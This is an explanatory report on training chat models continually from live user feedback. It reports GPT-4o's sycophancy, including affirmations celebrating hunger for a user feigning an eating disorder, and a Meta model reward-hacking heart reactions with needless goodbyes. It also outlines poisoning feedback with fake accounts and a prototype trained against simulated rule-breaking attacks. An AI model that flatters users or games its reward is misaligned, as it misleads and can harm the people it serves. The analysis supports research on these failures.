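Training favours honesty as long as $w$ is below one third. Moving $w$ from 0.3 to 0.4 looks like a minor adjustment, but it reverses the direction of training. Several changes can also do together what none does alone. If three changes each cut an honest reply's lead of 0.2 by 0.08, any one of them leaves a lead of 0.12, and all three turn it into a deficit of 0.04. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

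Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the model's flattery, but their share is unknown because OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without them. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came close to blaming the ratings alone by saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account, published later the same week, blamed the combination of changes and called this an early assessment. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

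### Why the tests let it through

The results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tracked problems such as hallucination and deception, but mainly to follow progress.

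In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each candidate model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was also a weaker check than it appeared, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just been added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and then score well on that measure in the test. A larger test would have reduced random error but not this bias.

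Some of the flattery was dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder and had asked for them. A user who really wanted such a reply might well have given it a thumbs-up.

### Three days to notice, one to reverse

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. That day its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Staff monitored usage and feedback for the next two days. By Sunday they could see the behaviour was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm without changing the weights.

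OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April, and it took about 24 hours. Copying the weights can hardly have taken a whole day, since Moonshot loads a trillion-parameter model in about 20 seconds. OpenAI says it went slowly to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting five days could reach a very large number of people.

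Two later faults also took days or weeks to correct. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected more content flags. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spends thinking before it answers, and accidentally also shortened it in the Extended setting. OpenAI says it restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. It did not have to roll back any weights, so almost all of the delay must have come from noticing the mistake or deciding what to do about it.

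After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised several new checks:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, hallucination and personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- The evaluations before release include tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates may go through an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model and comment on it.
- Hands-on testing by experts has more influence on the final decision.
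- OpenAI announces small updates as well as large ones, and lists their known limitations.

OpenAI also planned to change how it collects feedback and to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first account of the update short on detail, compared its second to a good report on a service outage. The comparison fits, except that an outage usually triggers an alarm automatically, unlike the problem with this update.

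A short-cycle loop could run an automated sycophancy test every five hours, but it couldn't fit in a volunteer phase or several days of conversation with expert testers for every checkpoint. It also couldn't measure long-term satisfaction within five hours.

### Would a faster cycle have helped?

A developer that retrains every few hours makes smaller changes, can stop after any of them, and can release a corrected model without waiting a month. On this view, the trouble with the April update was its size. All ChatGPT users received a large change in personality within two days, and a gradual change might have given OpenAI time to react before the problem became serious.

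But in April the users' ratings were part of the problem. A five-hour loop with the same reward would have made about 14 more updates between Thursday and Sunday, and each would probably have pushed the model further towards flattery. This drift would have reversed only if users had started to rate flattery poorly or someone had changed the reward. Users may tire of constant praise after a few weeks, but the A/B test showed no sign of this.

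The effect of speed depends on how early someone notices. Call the full April change in behaviour 1. In the actual release, users had the full change for about three days before OpenAI was sure of it and for about one more day before the old version was back, a total exposure of 4. Now suppose that a continual loop makes the same change steadily over ten days, or 0.1 a day. Once the change has reached a size $s$ at which people start to notice it, OpenAI again needs three days to be sure. It then stops training and takes a day to reverse the change. The total exposure is

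$$5s^2 + (3s + 0.45) + (s + 0.3) = 5s^2 + 4s + 0.75,$$

where the three parts are the build-up, the three days of growing suspicion and the day of reversal. If people start to notice at half the April change, the total is 4.0, exactly as in the sudden release. If they notice at a quarter, it is about 2.1. If they notice only at the full size, it is 9.75.

A gradual change is probably harder to notice than a sudden one, because each version is almost the same as the last. Complaints came quickly in April partly because millions of people saw the difference within the same weekend. A faster loop would therefore more likely have spread this fault than corrected it, unless OpenAI had regularly compared the model with a much older version, including for flattery.

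### How often new models arrive

Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other developers gave users a new model only every few months, as part of a named release. Release dates show how far this still holds. OpenAI's *Changelog* covers the models that outside developers use, including the chat model from ChatGPT. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* cover Grok (SpaceXSI is also known as SpaceXAI, and is called xAI below). *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) describes a run of Anthropic releases in September 2026. The intervals and averages in the table are calculated from the release dates.

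| Developer and models | Days between releases | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, August 2025 to September 2026 | 98, 28, 84, 50, 76, 56 | 65 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, everyday chat model, February to October 2026 | 21, 13, 50, 23, 27, 43, 62 | 34 | OpenAI |
| xAI, Grok 3 to Grok 4.7, April 2025 to September 2026 | 97, 133, 111, 120, 35, 40 | 89 | SpaceXSI |
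| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | Both in one month, in separate product lines | – | Last Week in AI |

The first row leaves out specialised models and smaller variants. The 120-day interval in the third row does not account for Grok 4.3, which xAI's notes omit but Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* lists with a release date of 27 May 2026.

Jain's description, "every few months", still fits the main models, although the interval at OpenAI is now about two months. The chat model changes roughly once a month, much like Meta's chat characters. Its average interval of 34 days is about 160 times as long as Cursor's five-hour cycle. The chat updates are not getting steadily closer together, since the last four intervals in that row grew from 23 days to 62.

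### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

A snapshot is a saved version of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that the developer can redirect from one snapshot to another. Customers whose software uses the alias get new versions automatically, while those who use a dated name keep that version until the developer retires it.

xAI has three kinds of name. The plain name of a model leads to the latest stable version, and the name with "latest" added leads to the newest one. A name with a date leads to one release, which xAI promises not to update. It recommends the first two for most users and dated names for work that demands consistency. The switch can be immediate. On 14 October 2026, xAI released Grok Voice 3.0 and pointed its "latest" voice alias to the new model, so customers using that alias changed models without doing anything.

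OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to a recent version of the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it in May, June, August and October 2026, and warns that it will keep updating it. It invites developers to try the alias but recommends other models for production. In January 2026, OpenAI redirected the aliases for some audio models and published the dated names of the old snapshots for anyone who wanted to go back to them.

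Dated versions don't last indefinitely either. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave customers six months' notice on 2 June 2026 that several older image models would be removed on 1 December. ChatGPT users usually get less notice. OpenAI gave them 90 days for its reasoning model o3, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 15 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026 but stayed available to outside developers. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 the following month, existing conversations continued on a newer model.

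A provider may also keep accepting a retired model's name but use a different model to answer the requests. xAI retired one of its image models on 2 November 2026, and SpaceXSI now answers requests for it with a newer, cheaper model at a low quality setting.

Laboratories make explicit statements about weights less often than about names. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had become about 40 per cent faster for outside developers and added that the model and its weights were unchanged. That assurance covers only that change. Behaviour can also change under a fixed name for reasons other than new weights. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a fault in the way they encoded images. It advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

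### Grok's weekly improvements

xAI has made the strongest public claims about rapid updating. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X in July 2025, the company said that X's users helped it find problems quickly and update the model, as CBS News reported. That describes staff who learn of a fault and then retrain the model, which any laboratory might do.

Elon Musk went further in February 2026 and promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.20, with release notes for each. BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* said this suggested that the model was learning continuously or going through rapid fine-tuning. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* stated as fact that the model has a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates it every week from real-world use. At the end of March, Musk repeated that Grok was getting faster and smarter every week, according to BASENOR's *Grok Is Getting Faster and Smarter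 Every Week, Musk Says*.

BASENOR sells Tesla accessories, so its blog is a poor source on how xAI trains models. The blog also says Grok's competitors release major updates only every 6 to 12 months, which is wrong for OpenAI. Its own dates don't quite fit a weekly schedule either, since the first two betas of Grok 4.20 appeared two weeks apart, on 17 February and 3 March.

xAI's notes for outside developers list Grok 4.20 on 10 March and contain no weekly updates to it. This doesn't refute Musk, because the notes don't cover the Grok app, where the company could have changed the model more often. Weekly improvement also needn't involve new weights. Engineers can make a service faster, rewrite its system prompt or give it better tools, and users may reasonably call the result smarter. The public evidence supports frequent product updates and is silent on whether user interactions changed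 the weights every week.

Anthropic's best-known statements on continual learning are predictions, not descriptions of a system in service. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic was publicly emphasizing slowing down. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next main model from November to January and introduced a 14-day "cooling-off period" after training, during which it may not use a new model to speed up further development. A five-hour loop would produce 67 checkpoints in that time. As InfoCity describes it,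 the rule wouldn't stop Anthropic from serving a new checkpoint to customers, but a laboratory that also uses the live model for its own research would have to keep an older version for that purpose.

Amodei also asked the US government to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. OpenAI's average of 65 days between main models would just meet the lower limit. The effect on a continual loop would depend on how the rule defined a generation. If every checkpoint counted as one, the loop would be illegal, and if none did, a developer could avoid the pauses by never naming a new model.

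### Rumours of unannounced checkpoints

Users often suspect that a laboratory has quietly replaced a model. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asks when OpenAI redirected its aliases, and another participant complains that some of these changes happen by stealth. A stronger rumour is that laboratories serve intermediate checkpoints from unfinished training runs. Neither OpenAI's changelog nor xAI's release notes mentions this practice.

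The suspicion is partly right. As the account of the April update shows, OpenAI gives candidate models to a small number of ChatGPT users before release, so some people do talk to a model that OpenAI hasn't announced and may never release. But these candidates have passed offline evaluations and safety checks, and they are not a stream of checkpoints from an unfinished training run.

A noticeable change in a model's answers is weak evidence that its weights have changed, because many other things can cause it. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default personality in January 2026 through the system prompt alone. Answers have also changed because of adjustments to thinking time and image encoding, redirected model aliases, and the routing error that sent Claude users to the wrong servers.

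Outsiders could more easily check whether a model's weights had changed if they could see the probabilities of its output tokens, since new weights would usually shift these even when the chosen words stayed the same. Neither company's newest models provide them. GPT-6 Astra doesn't supply the probabilities, and xAI has ignored requests for them since Grok 4.20. Customers have to compare samples of whole answers instead. To reliably detect an answer's frequency rising from 50 to 55 per cent, a customer would need about 1,600 samples from each version. Even then, she couldn't tell whether the weights or the hidden prompt had changed.

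### Why businesses want a fixed model

In an older reference page, OpenAI warns that the same messages could work differently after a move from one GPT-4o snapshot to the next, and recommends that developers pin the version and write their own evaluations. For example, a company might spend weeks adjusting its instructions so that a model fills in insurance forms correctly, only for an update to make the model add an unwanted friendly introduction. Researchers have a similar problem. In *Feature Request*, a user asks OpenAI for a dated version of a GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour can't change after the results are published.

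The uncertainty also affects developers who use a model through another company's product. In *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a developer asks whether Replit uses a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o or an alias, because whether his project will keep working depends on the answer.

Testing every checkpoint would be expensive for a business. If its evaluation consists of 1,000 agent sessions like the one priced earlier at 52 cents, each run costs $520. Testing twelve releases a year would cost about $6,200. A five-hour loop produces 1,752 checkpoints a year, and testing all of them would cost about $910,000, not including the work of reading the results and fixing what broke.

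The developer could instead let customers keep any checkpoint they liked, but that would soon be expensive too. If it released a checkpoint every five hours and gave six months' notice before retiring each one, about 870 would be available at once. Storing them is affordable, but if each needed even one running copy on 16 chips, the number in Moonshot's smallest benchmark, the developer would have to reserve about 14,000 chips, most of them idle.

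A sensible compromise is to freeze one checkpoint a month for businesses and let the loop continue behind an alias. Only about six frozen versions would then be in service at once. But businesses would be back to periodic refresh, getting new weights about as often as OpenAI already updates its chat model, and only people who use the alias would benefit from the loop's speed.

The loop would also lose fresh data from customers who fix a model version. The replies they receive come from weights that may be months old, so the data are off-policy. A large service could easily spare the volume, but losing this traffic would also bias the remaining data, which is more serious. Businesses with demanding, carefully tested work are the most likely to fix a version and casual users the least, so the live data would contain plenty of everyday chat and too little of the professional work that the developer's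 largest customers pay for.

Some individual users want stability as well. After the April rollback, a participant in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* asked for a list of changes before each update and the option to postpone or decline it. A developer that gave every ChatGPT user this option would have to run many more old versions and would collect feedback on the newest one only from users who had accepted it.

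## User reactions as reward, and reward models that go out of date

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do this for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how a team at Meta turned these reactions into a reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then tested the result on live users. The team trained offline on past reactions rather than retraining in short cycles, but a live training loop for a general chatbot would have to rely on similar signals.

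### Learning to predict a heart

The team wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. It checked the link to satisfaction using retention, meaning whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8 per cent higher. For the same increase in thumbs-up, the odds were 5 per cent higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7 per cent lower. These correlations do not establish cause, because people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

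The reward model is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, altered to output the probability that the user will add a heart to a reply. It reads up to ten turns of the conversation, the latest request and the reply. Meta trained it on a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. At the rate users normally add hearts, collecting 100,000 takes 100 million replies.

A missing heart is weak evidence about a reply's quality. Of every thousand replies, 999 have no heart, including most of the good ones, and the training data count them all as negatives. The reward model therefore learns which replies users react to rather than which replies are good. Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal.

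On conversations more recent than its training data, the reward model scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't 85 per cent of the time. The team also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chat model on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. But Meta had not optimised any of those ten models for hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

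### Three rewards in one training run

Meta combined the heart score with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on the choices of expert annotators. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The policy generated several replies to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest score. A penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point. One run took 256 H100s for one to two days. At the rental price used earlier, that would work out to roughly 28,000 to 55,000 dollars.

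Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and trained three versions, each with a different weight on hearts. The table gives their results.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Predicted heart score | Hearts in live test | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.0221 | – | 0.72% |
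| Moderate | 0.1 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 0.0293 | +28% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million live prompts. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million replies. The moderate version received about 1,100, an increase with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. The aggressive version received 1,280, an increase with an interval of 18.7 to 37.4 per cent.

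The predicted scores rose by 18 and 33 per cent, within both intervals. So the reward model still predicted hearts fairly well under optimisation, and the problem was what hearts measure.

The paper puts the loss of helpfulness at 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages mean little because reward scores have no natural zero. The differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the helpfulness scores are well calibrated, the differences imply that annotators would prefer the baseline to the moderate version about 52 per cent of the time and to the aggressive version about 56 per cent of the time (arithmetic), which is a real but limited loss.

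The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship conversations, where users already gave them.

### Too many goodbyes

People often add a heart as they leave a conversation, and in Meta's training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who kept typing gibberish.

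The goodbyes themselves added few hearts. In a million replies, the aggressive version wrote about 21,000 more goodbyes than the baseline. If each goodbye raised the chance of a heart from the usual 0.1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, probably the tone. A small flaw in the reward can therefore change behaviour a lot while barely increasing the reward.

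Han and colleagues saw visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version and considered the moderate one a healthy balance. But the moderate version's goodbyes had nearly tripled, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so they seem to differ only in degree. The paper's headline gain of 28 per cent also comes from the aggressive version.

Meta limited the problem by keeping the weight on hearts low. As a better remedy for the future, the team suggests rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A goodbye could then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not at the beginning. Composer's needless questions to users would need a similar condition.

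### How a reward model goes out of date

Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the score from a fixed reward model and $r_t(x,y)$ the score that users would really give at time $t$. With $d_t$ for the mix of requests and $\pi_t$ for the policy, the average error is

$$E_t = \sum_x d_t(x)\sum_y \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\bigl|\hat r(x,y)-r_t(x,y)\bigr|.$$

The reward model can become stale because any of the other three terms changes.

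The policy $\pi_t$ changes whenever training succeeds. Suppose users prefer one compliment in a reply to none, and slightly prefer two to one, but find five unbearable. If the old policy never gave more than two, a simple reward model will learn that more compliments are better and give five the highest score. Collecting more of the old policy's replies won't help, because none contains five compliments. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that a reward model too simple to fit human judgement everywhere will score a changed policy's replies wrongly, even with unlimited data from the old policy. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that reward models were less accurate on unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar replies, and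 that unfamiliar replies reduced accuracy more.

Users' judgements $r_t$ change too. Users may like a chatbot's cheerful farewell at first but tire of it by the tenth week. Anthropic may have seen a mild form of this in its early assistant research. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found smaller gaps between some models' ratings than an earlier study had. They thought a different sampling method was the main reason, but also suspected that the raters' expectations had changed after they spent time with better models.

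Finally, the tasks $d_t$ change. If Meta AI began to book restaurants, a reward model trained on chat could recognise a friendly confirmation but could not detect that the table was booked for the wrong day.

A five-hour loop makes the policy change faster but has little effect on how quickly users' tastes and tasks change, so even a developer that stopped training would need to check its reward model from time to time.

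### Over-optimisation when nothing else changes

A fixed reward model can also fail while users and tasks stay the same. Training favours outputs with high scores, and some outputs score highly only because the reward model is wrong. Researchers call the resulting decline over-optimisation. It overlaps with staleness caused by a changing policy, but not with staleness caused by changing users or tasks. Over-optimisation is the more likely cause when a reward model fails during an afternoon's training run, but if the reward model gets worse over six months while the policy is frozen, the users or tasks have changed.

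Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a setting where they knew the right answer. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it from up to 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues then trained policies on the imitations and scored them with the original. They measured how far a policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the output probabilities of the new policy with those of the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

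$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first term is the gain from training on a roughly correct reward, and the second is the growing harm from its errors. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it peaks at 1.79 at a distance of about 4.5 and falls to 0.79 at a distance of 10, even though the imitation's own score keeps rising.

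The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences.

Gao and colleagues also estimated what a developer gains by refreshing the reward model. If $k$ successive reward models each cover an equal part of the distance, the final score increases by

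$$\beta d \log k.$$

In the example, using two reward models on the way to a distance of 10 adds about 2.8 to the score, and using four adds about 5.5. Each time the number of reward models doubles, the score rises by the same amount, but there are twice as many refreshes to pay for. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and Gao and colleagues expect it to stop holding when the steps become very short. It therefore supports occasional refreshes but gives little evidence about a loop with 1,752 cycles a year.

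Collecting more labels of the same kind is a poor substitute. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter one. The achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may move, again measured by KL. If labels are the limit, going from one million comparisons to ten million raises the gain by about 8 per cent (arithmetic). But the theory assumes that the developer picks the pairs to compare without knowing anything about their quality. A refresh breaks that assumption on purpose, since it compares replies from a policy that has already improved. This is a good reason to spend a labelling budget on recent replies.

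### Weekly labelling at Anthropic and Meta

In 2022 Anthropic did this by hand for about five weeks. About once a week, Bai and colleagues gave their newest models to paid crowdworkers, who chatted with them and picked the better of two replies at each turn. The team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, then trained new reward models and new policies. It started each policy afresh instead of continuing to train the last one.

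The reason was that their reward models became unreliable at high scores, where they had few examples. The team had shown this by splitting its data in half, training a policy on a reward model from one half and checking it with a reward model from the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher. The raters' choices also became harder to predict as the policies improved. The final reward model predicted them correctly in 74 per cent of comparisons from the earliest models and 67 per cent of those from the newest.

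Fresh data helped even when the total amount stayed the same. Crowdworkers preferred a policy trained on about 44,000 old and new comparisons to one trained on the same number of old comparisons only.

The weekly rounds produced 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. A week's comparisons spread over five-hour cycles would give each cycle only about 130. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained from scratch on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, though updating a good model may take fewer. Collecting 4,400 comparisons for every cycle would mean 7.7 million a year. At an assumed dollar per comparison, that would cost more than the 5.3 million dollars estimated earlier for the training computation.

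Meta worked on a larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting more than a million comparisons of its own in weekly batches. It gave a similar reason, that a reward model quickly loses accuracy if it isn't trained on the kind of replies the latest policy writes. Both companies refreshed their data weekly, and a five-hour loop would do so about 34 times as often.

### Reward models that learn alongside the policy

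Several recent methods try to keep the reward model current without new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates this model during training, using the policy's own replies. The policy writes a group of replies to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. An extra output of the reward model predicts the average score for that prompt. The method discards replies that score close to the average, then trains the reward model to score the better ones higher and the worse ones lower.

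This raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent. Further training on an existing set of comparisons gave 76.4 per cent, and the new method with a frozen policy gave 76.5. Replies from a changing policy therefore seem to help, but by less than a percentage point. The models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

The obvious weakness is that the reward model is trained on its own scores. If it scores cheerful goodbyes too highly, it will place them above the average and learn to score them even higher. Accuracy fell to about 69 per cent in a simpler variant that used each group's plain average instead of the learned prediction. Even the successful version gets no new feedback from users, so it can't detect changes in their tastes.

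In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and retrain only a small part of it at each step. They report length-controlled win rates 2.9 to 6.1 per cent higher on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers. Wang and colleagues, who were comparing the method with their own, found gains of about 0.3 and 1.1 points on two other models.

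*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that, at each iteration, recalibrates a scoring model on examples with human feedback, then uses it to score the rest. A few new human judgements could then correct the scores of a large batch, provided people keep supplying them.

Huang, Xia and colleagues call it computationally prohibitive to retrain the whole reward model at each iteration. That is fair for training with thousands of steps, but in a live loop the model needs to be retrained at most once per cycle. Retraining a reward model the size of Meta's on a million examples, assuming 2,000 tokens each, would take about 67 GPU-hours and cost about $300. The heart reactions are harder to get, since a service with a million replies an hour would need about four days to collect 100,000 of them.

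### Rewards without a preference model

A developer can also calculate the reward directly from users' behaviour, as Cursor does when it scores accepted and rejected suggestions. The developer then has no reward model to retrain, and a change in users' tastes shows up in the next batch. But the meaning of the behaviour can change. If a new version of an editor lets programmers accept suggestions with a more convenient key, acceptance will rise even if the suggestions are no better.

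Follow-up messages contain more information than clicks. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to split each message into separate points. A factual correction should change the model's general behaviour, while a request for a kitchen analogy applies only in some contexts. An unrelated request for a poem is irrelevant to the earlier answer. They train one adapter on the first kind of point and another on the second, without a reward model. The method still depends on a fixed model to sort the points correctly.

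Checkable outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests, don't depend on how anyone feels. A correct proof stays correct, so a reward for mathematics can stay valid for years, but a software test may go out of date when a library changes. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to check, so a policy can over-optimise them like any other fixed reward.

An AI judge with written rules is the easiest reward source to correct. Meta could add a sentence telling the judge to mark down unprompted goodbyes, and it would apply at once. However, someone first has to notice the problem, and a policy can learn to get high scores from the judge without behaving better.

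The table compares the options. The speeds are rough judgements and the dollar figures are arithmetic from the prices and assumptions above.

| Source of reward | What goes out of date | How fast | Cost of a refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on hearts | Its predictions, as replies, users and tasks change | Days or weeks while the policy is training | Four days of reactions at a million replies an hour, plus about $300 of computation |
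| Model trained on paid comparisons | The same | The same; Anthropic refreshed about weekly | About $4,400 for a week's labels |
| Behaviour scored directly | The link between the behaviour and satisfaction | At a product change, or slowly with habits | Engineers' time to revise the scoring |
| Checkable outcomes | Tests and requirements | Years in mathematics, possibly days in software | Engineers' time to rewrite tests |
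| AI judge with written rules | The rules, and the judge's resistance to flattery | As soon as the policy finds a gap | A few edited sentences, plus about $1,000 to rescore 5 billion tokens with a judge of Composer's size |

For coding, a developer can combine tests with users' behaviour and avoid most of the labelling. Much of a general assistant's traffic has no checkable answer, so the developer depends more on judges and users' reactions, and on paid people to check both.

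### Permission to train

An AI company can't train on everything its deployed models produce. Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on consumers' conversations unless the user switched this off. Both excluded business products and developer traffic by default. Cursor offered a privacy mode that kept users' code out of training. OpenAI also warned that it might train on a whole conversation if the user rated a reply in it, even if that user had opted out.

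Suppose 60 per cent of a service's replies go to businesses and a quarter of the rest go to consumers who have opted out. The developer may then use only the remaining 30 per cent. That is plenty for most purposes, but collecting 100,000 hearts would now take over 330 million replies. The data would also contain less professional work, as it does when businesses stay on old snapshots.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with a fast loop. Anthropic promised in its 2025 terms not to use deleted conversations in future training, and European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances. Under periodic refresh, a user has weeks or months to delete a conversation before training begins. In a five-hour loop, the conversation may have changed the weights by the evening, and its effect can't then be removed. The developer could wait, say, a week before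 using each conversation, but by then the data would be stale.

Deletion also makes a bad reward harder to repair, because some of the interactions that need rescoring after a rollback will no longer exist.

### Biased and malicious feedback

Users who choose to react are a skewed sample of all users. As an invented example, suppose that a tenth of Meta AI's users love warm replies and give hearts to 1 per cent of them, while everyone else gives hearts to 0.01 per cent. The overall rate would be about 0.11 per cent, close to the real one, but that tenth would supply 92 per cent of the hearts. A policy trained on those hearts would learn the preferences of a small minority.

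Paid labelling is skewed too. In Bai and colleagues' study, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 per cent of the data, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63 per cent of the time. But a developer knows who its raters are and can recruit different ones. It can also ask a random sample of users for a rating, which is a small annoyance to them but reaches people who would never volunteer one.

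Sparse feedback is also easy to manipulate. A service with a million replies an hour would collect about 5,000 genuine hearts in five hours. An attacker with 500 accounts that each gave ten hearts would add another 5,000. The attacker would control half of the positive examples with 0.1 per cent of the traffic, and could use them to favour a product, a political claim or a way of answering dangerous questions. Limiting each account to one heart per cycle would cut the attacker's share to about 9 per cent.

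Han and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback is sometimes adversarial. They kept such examples in the training data and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the harm. That reward gives some protection against dangerous replies but hardly any against an attacker who promotes a brand of shoes, because no safety reward would penalise the promotion. To catch such an attacker, a developer would need to look for groups of accounts that behave alike, but a five-hour training loop would often have trained on their heart reactions before anyone found them.

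## Research systems that learn while serving, and context as a substitute

*CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"), by researchers at Resolute Labs and two other organisations, describes a prototype that learns from its interactions while it serves them. Its workload consists entirely of hostile users. An application sends requests to the prototype as it would to any chat model, and the model behind it changes with use.

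### Learning from 100 attacks

The prototype runs Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on two H100s. One GPU answers requests and the other trains. Each reply goes into a buffer with its score. Once the buffer holds 32 replies, the training GPU starts updating a low-rank adapter on random batches of 32, which can include replies it has already used. The server loads each new version of the adapter while running. The buffer holds at most 512 replies and discards any older than a set number of updates. If it held 100 replies and kept each for 50 updates, training would use each reply 16 times on average.

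In the test task, the system prompt gives the model several rules, such as keeping a codeword secret and writing only formal English. A second model plays a user who tries to make the first model break a rule. This attacker has up to three tries per scenario and receives the result after each. A program checks every reply against the rules. Before training, the model withstood 54.3 per cent of attacks when the attacker had one try and 27.2 per cent when it had three.

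The team used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. After training the model on each group, the team tested it on all five. Forgetting is the average drop, across the earlier groups, from the model's best score on a group to its final score on that group.

| Method | Success on later, unseen groups | Forgetting | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past attacks kept in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
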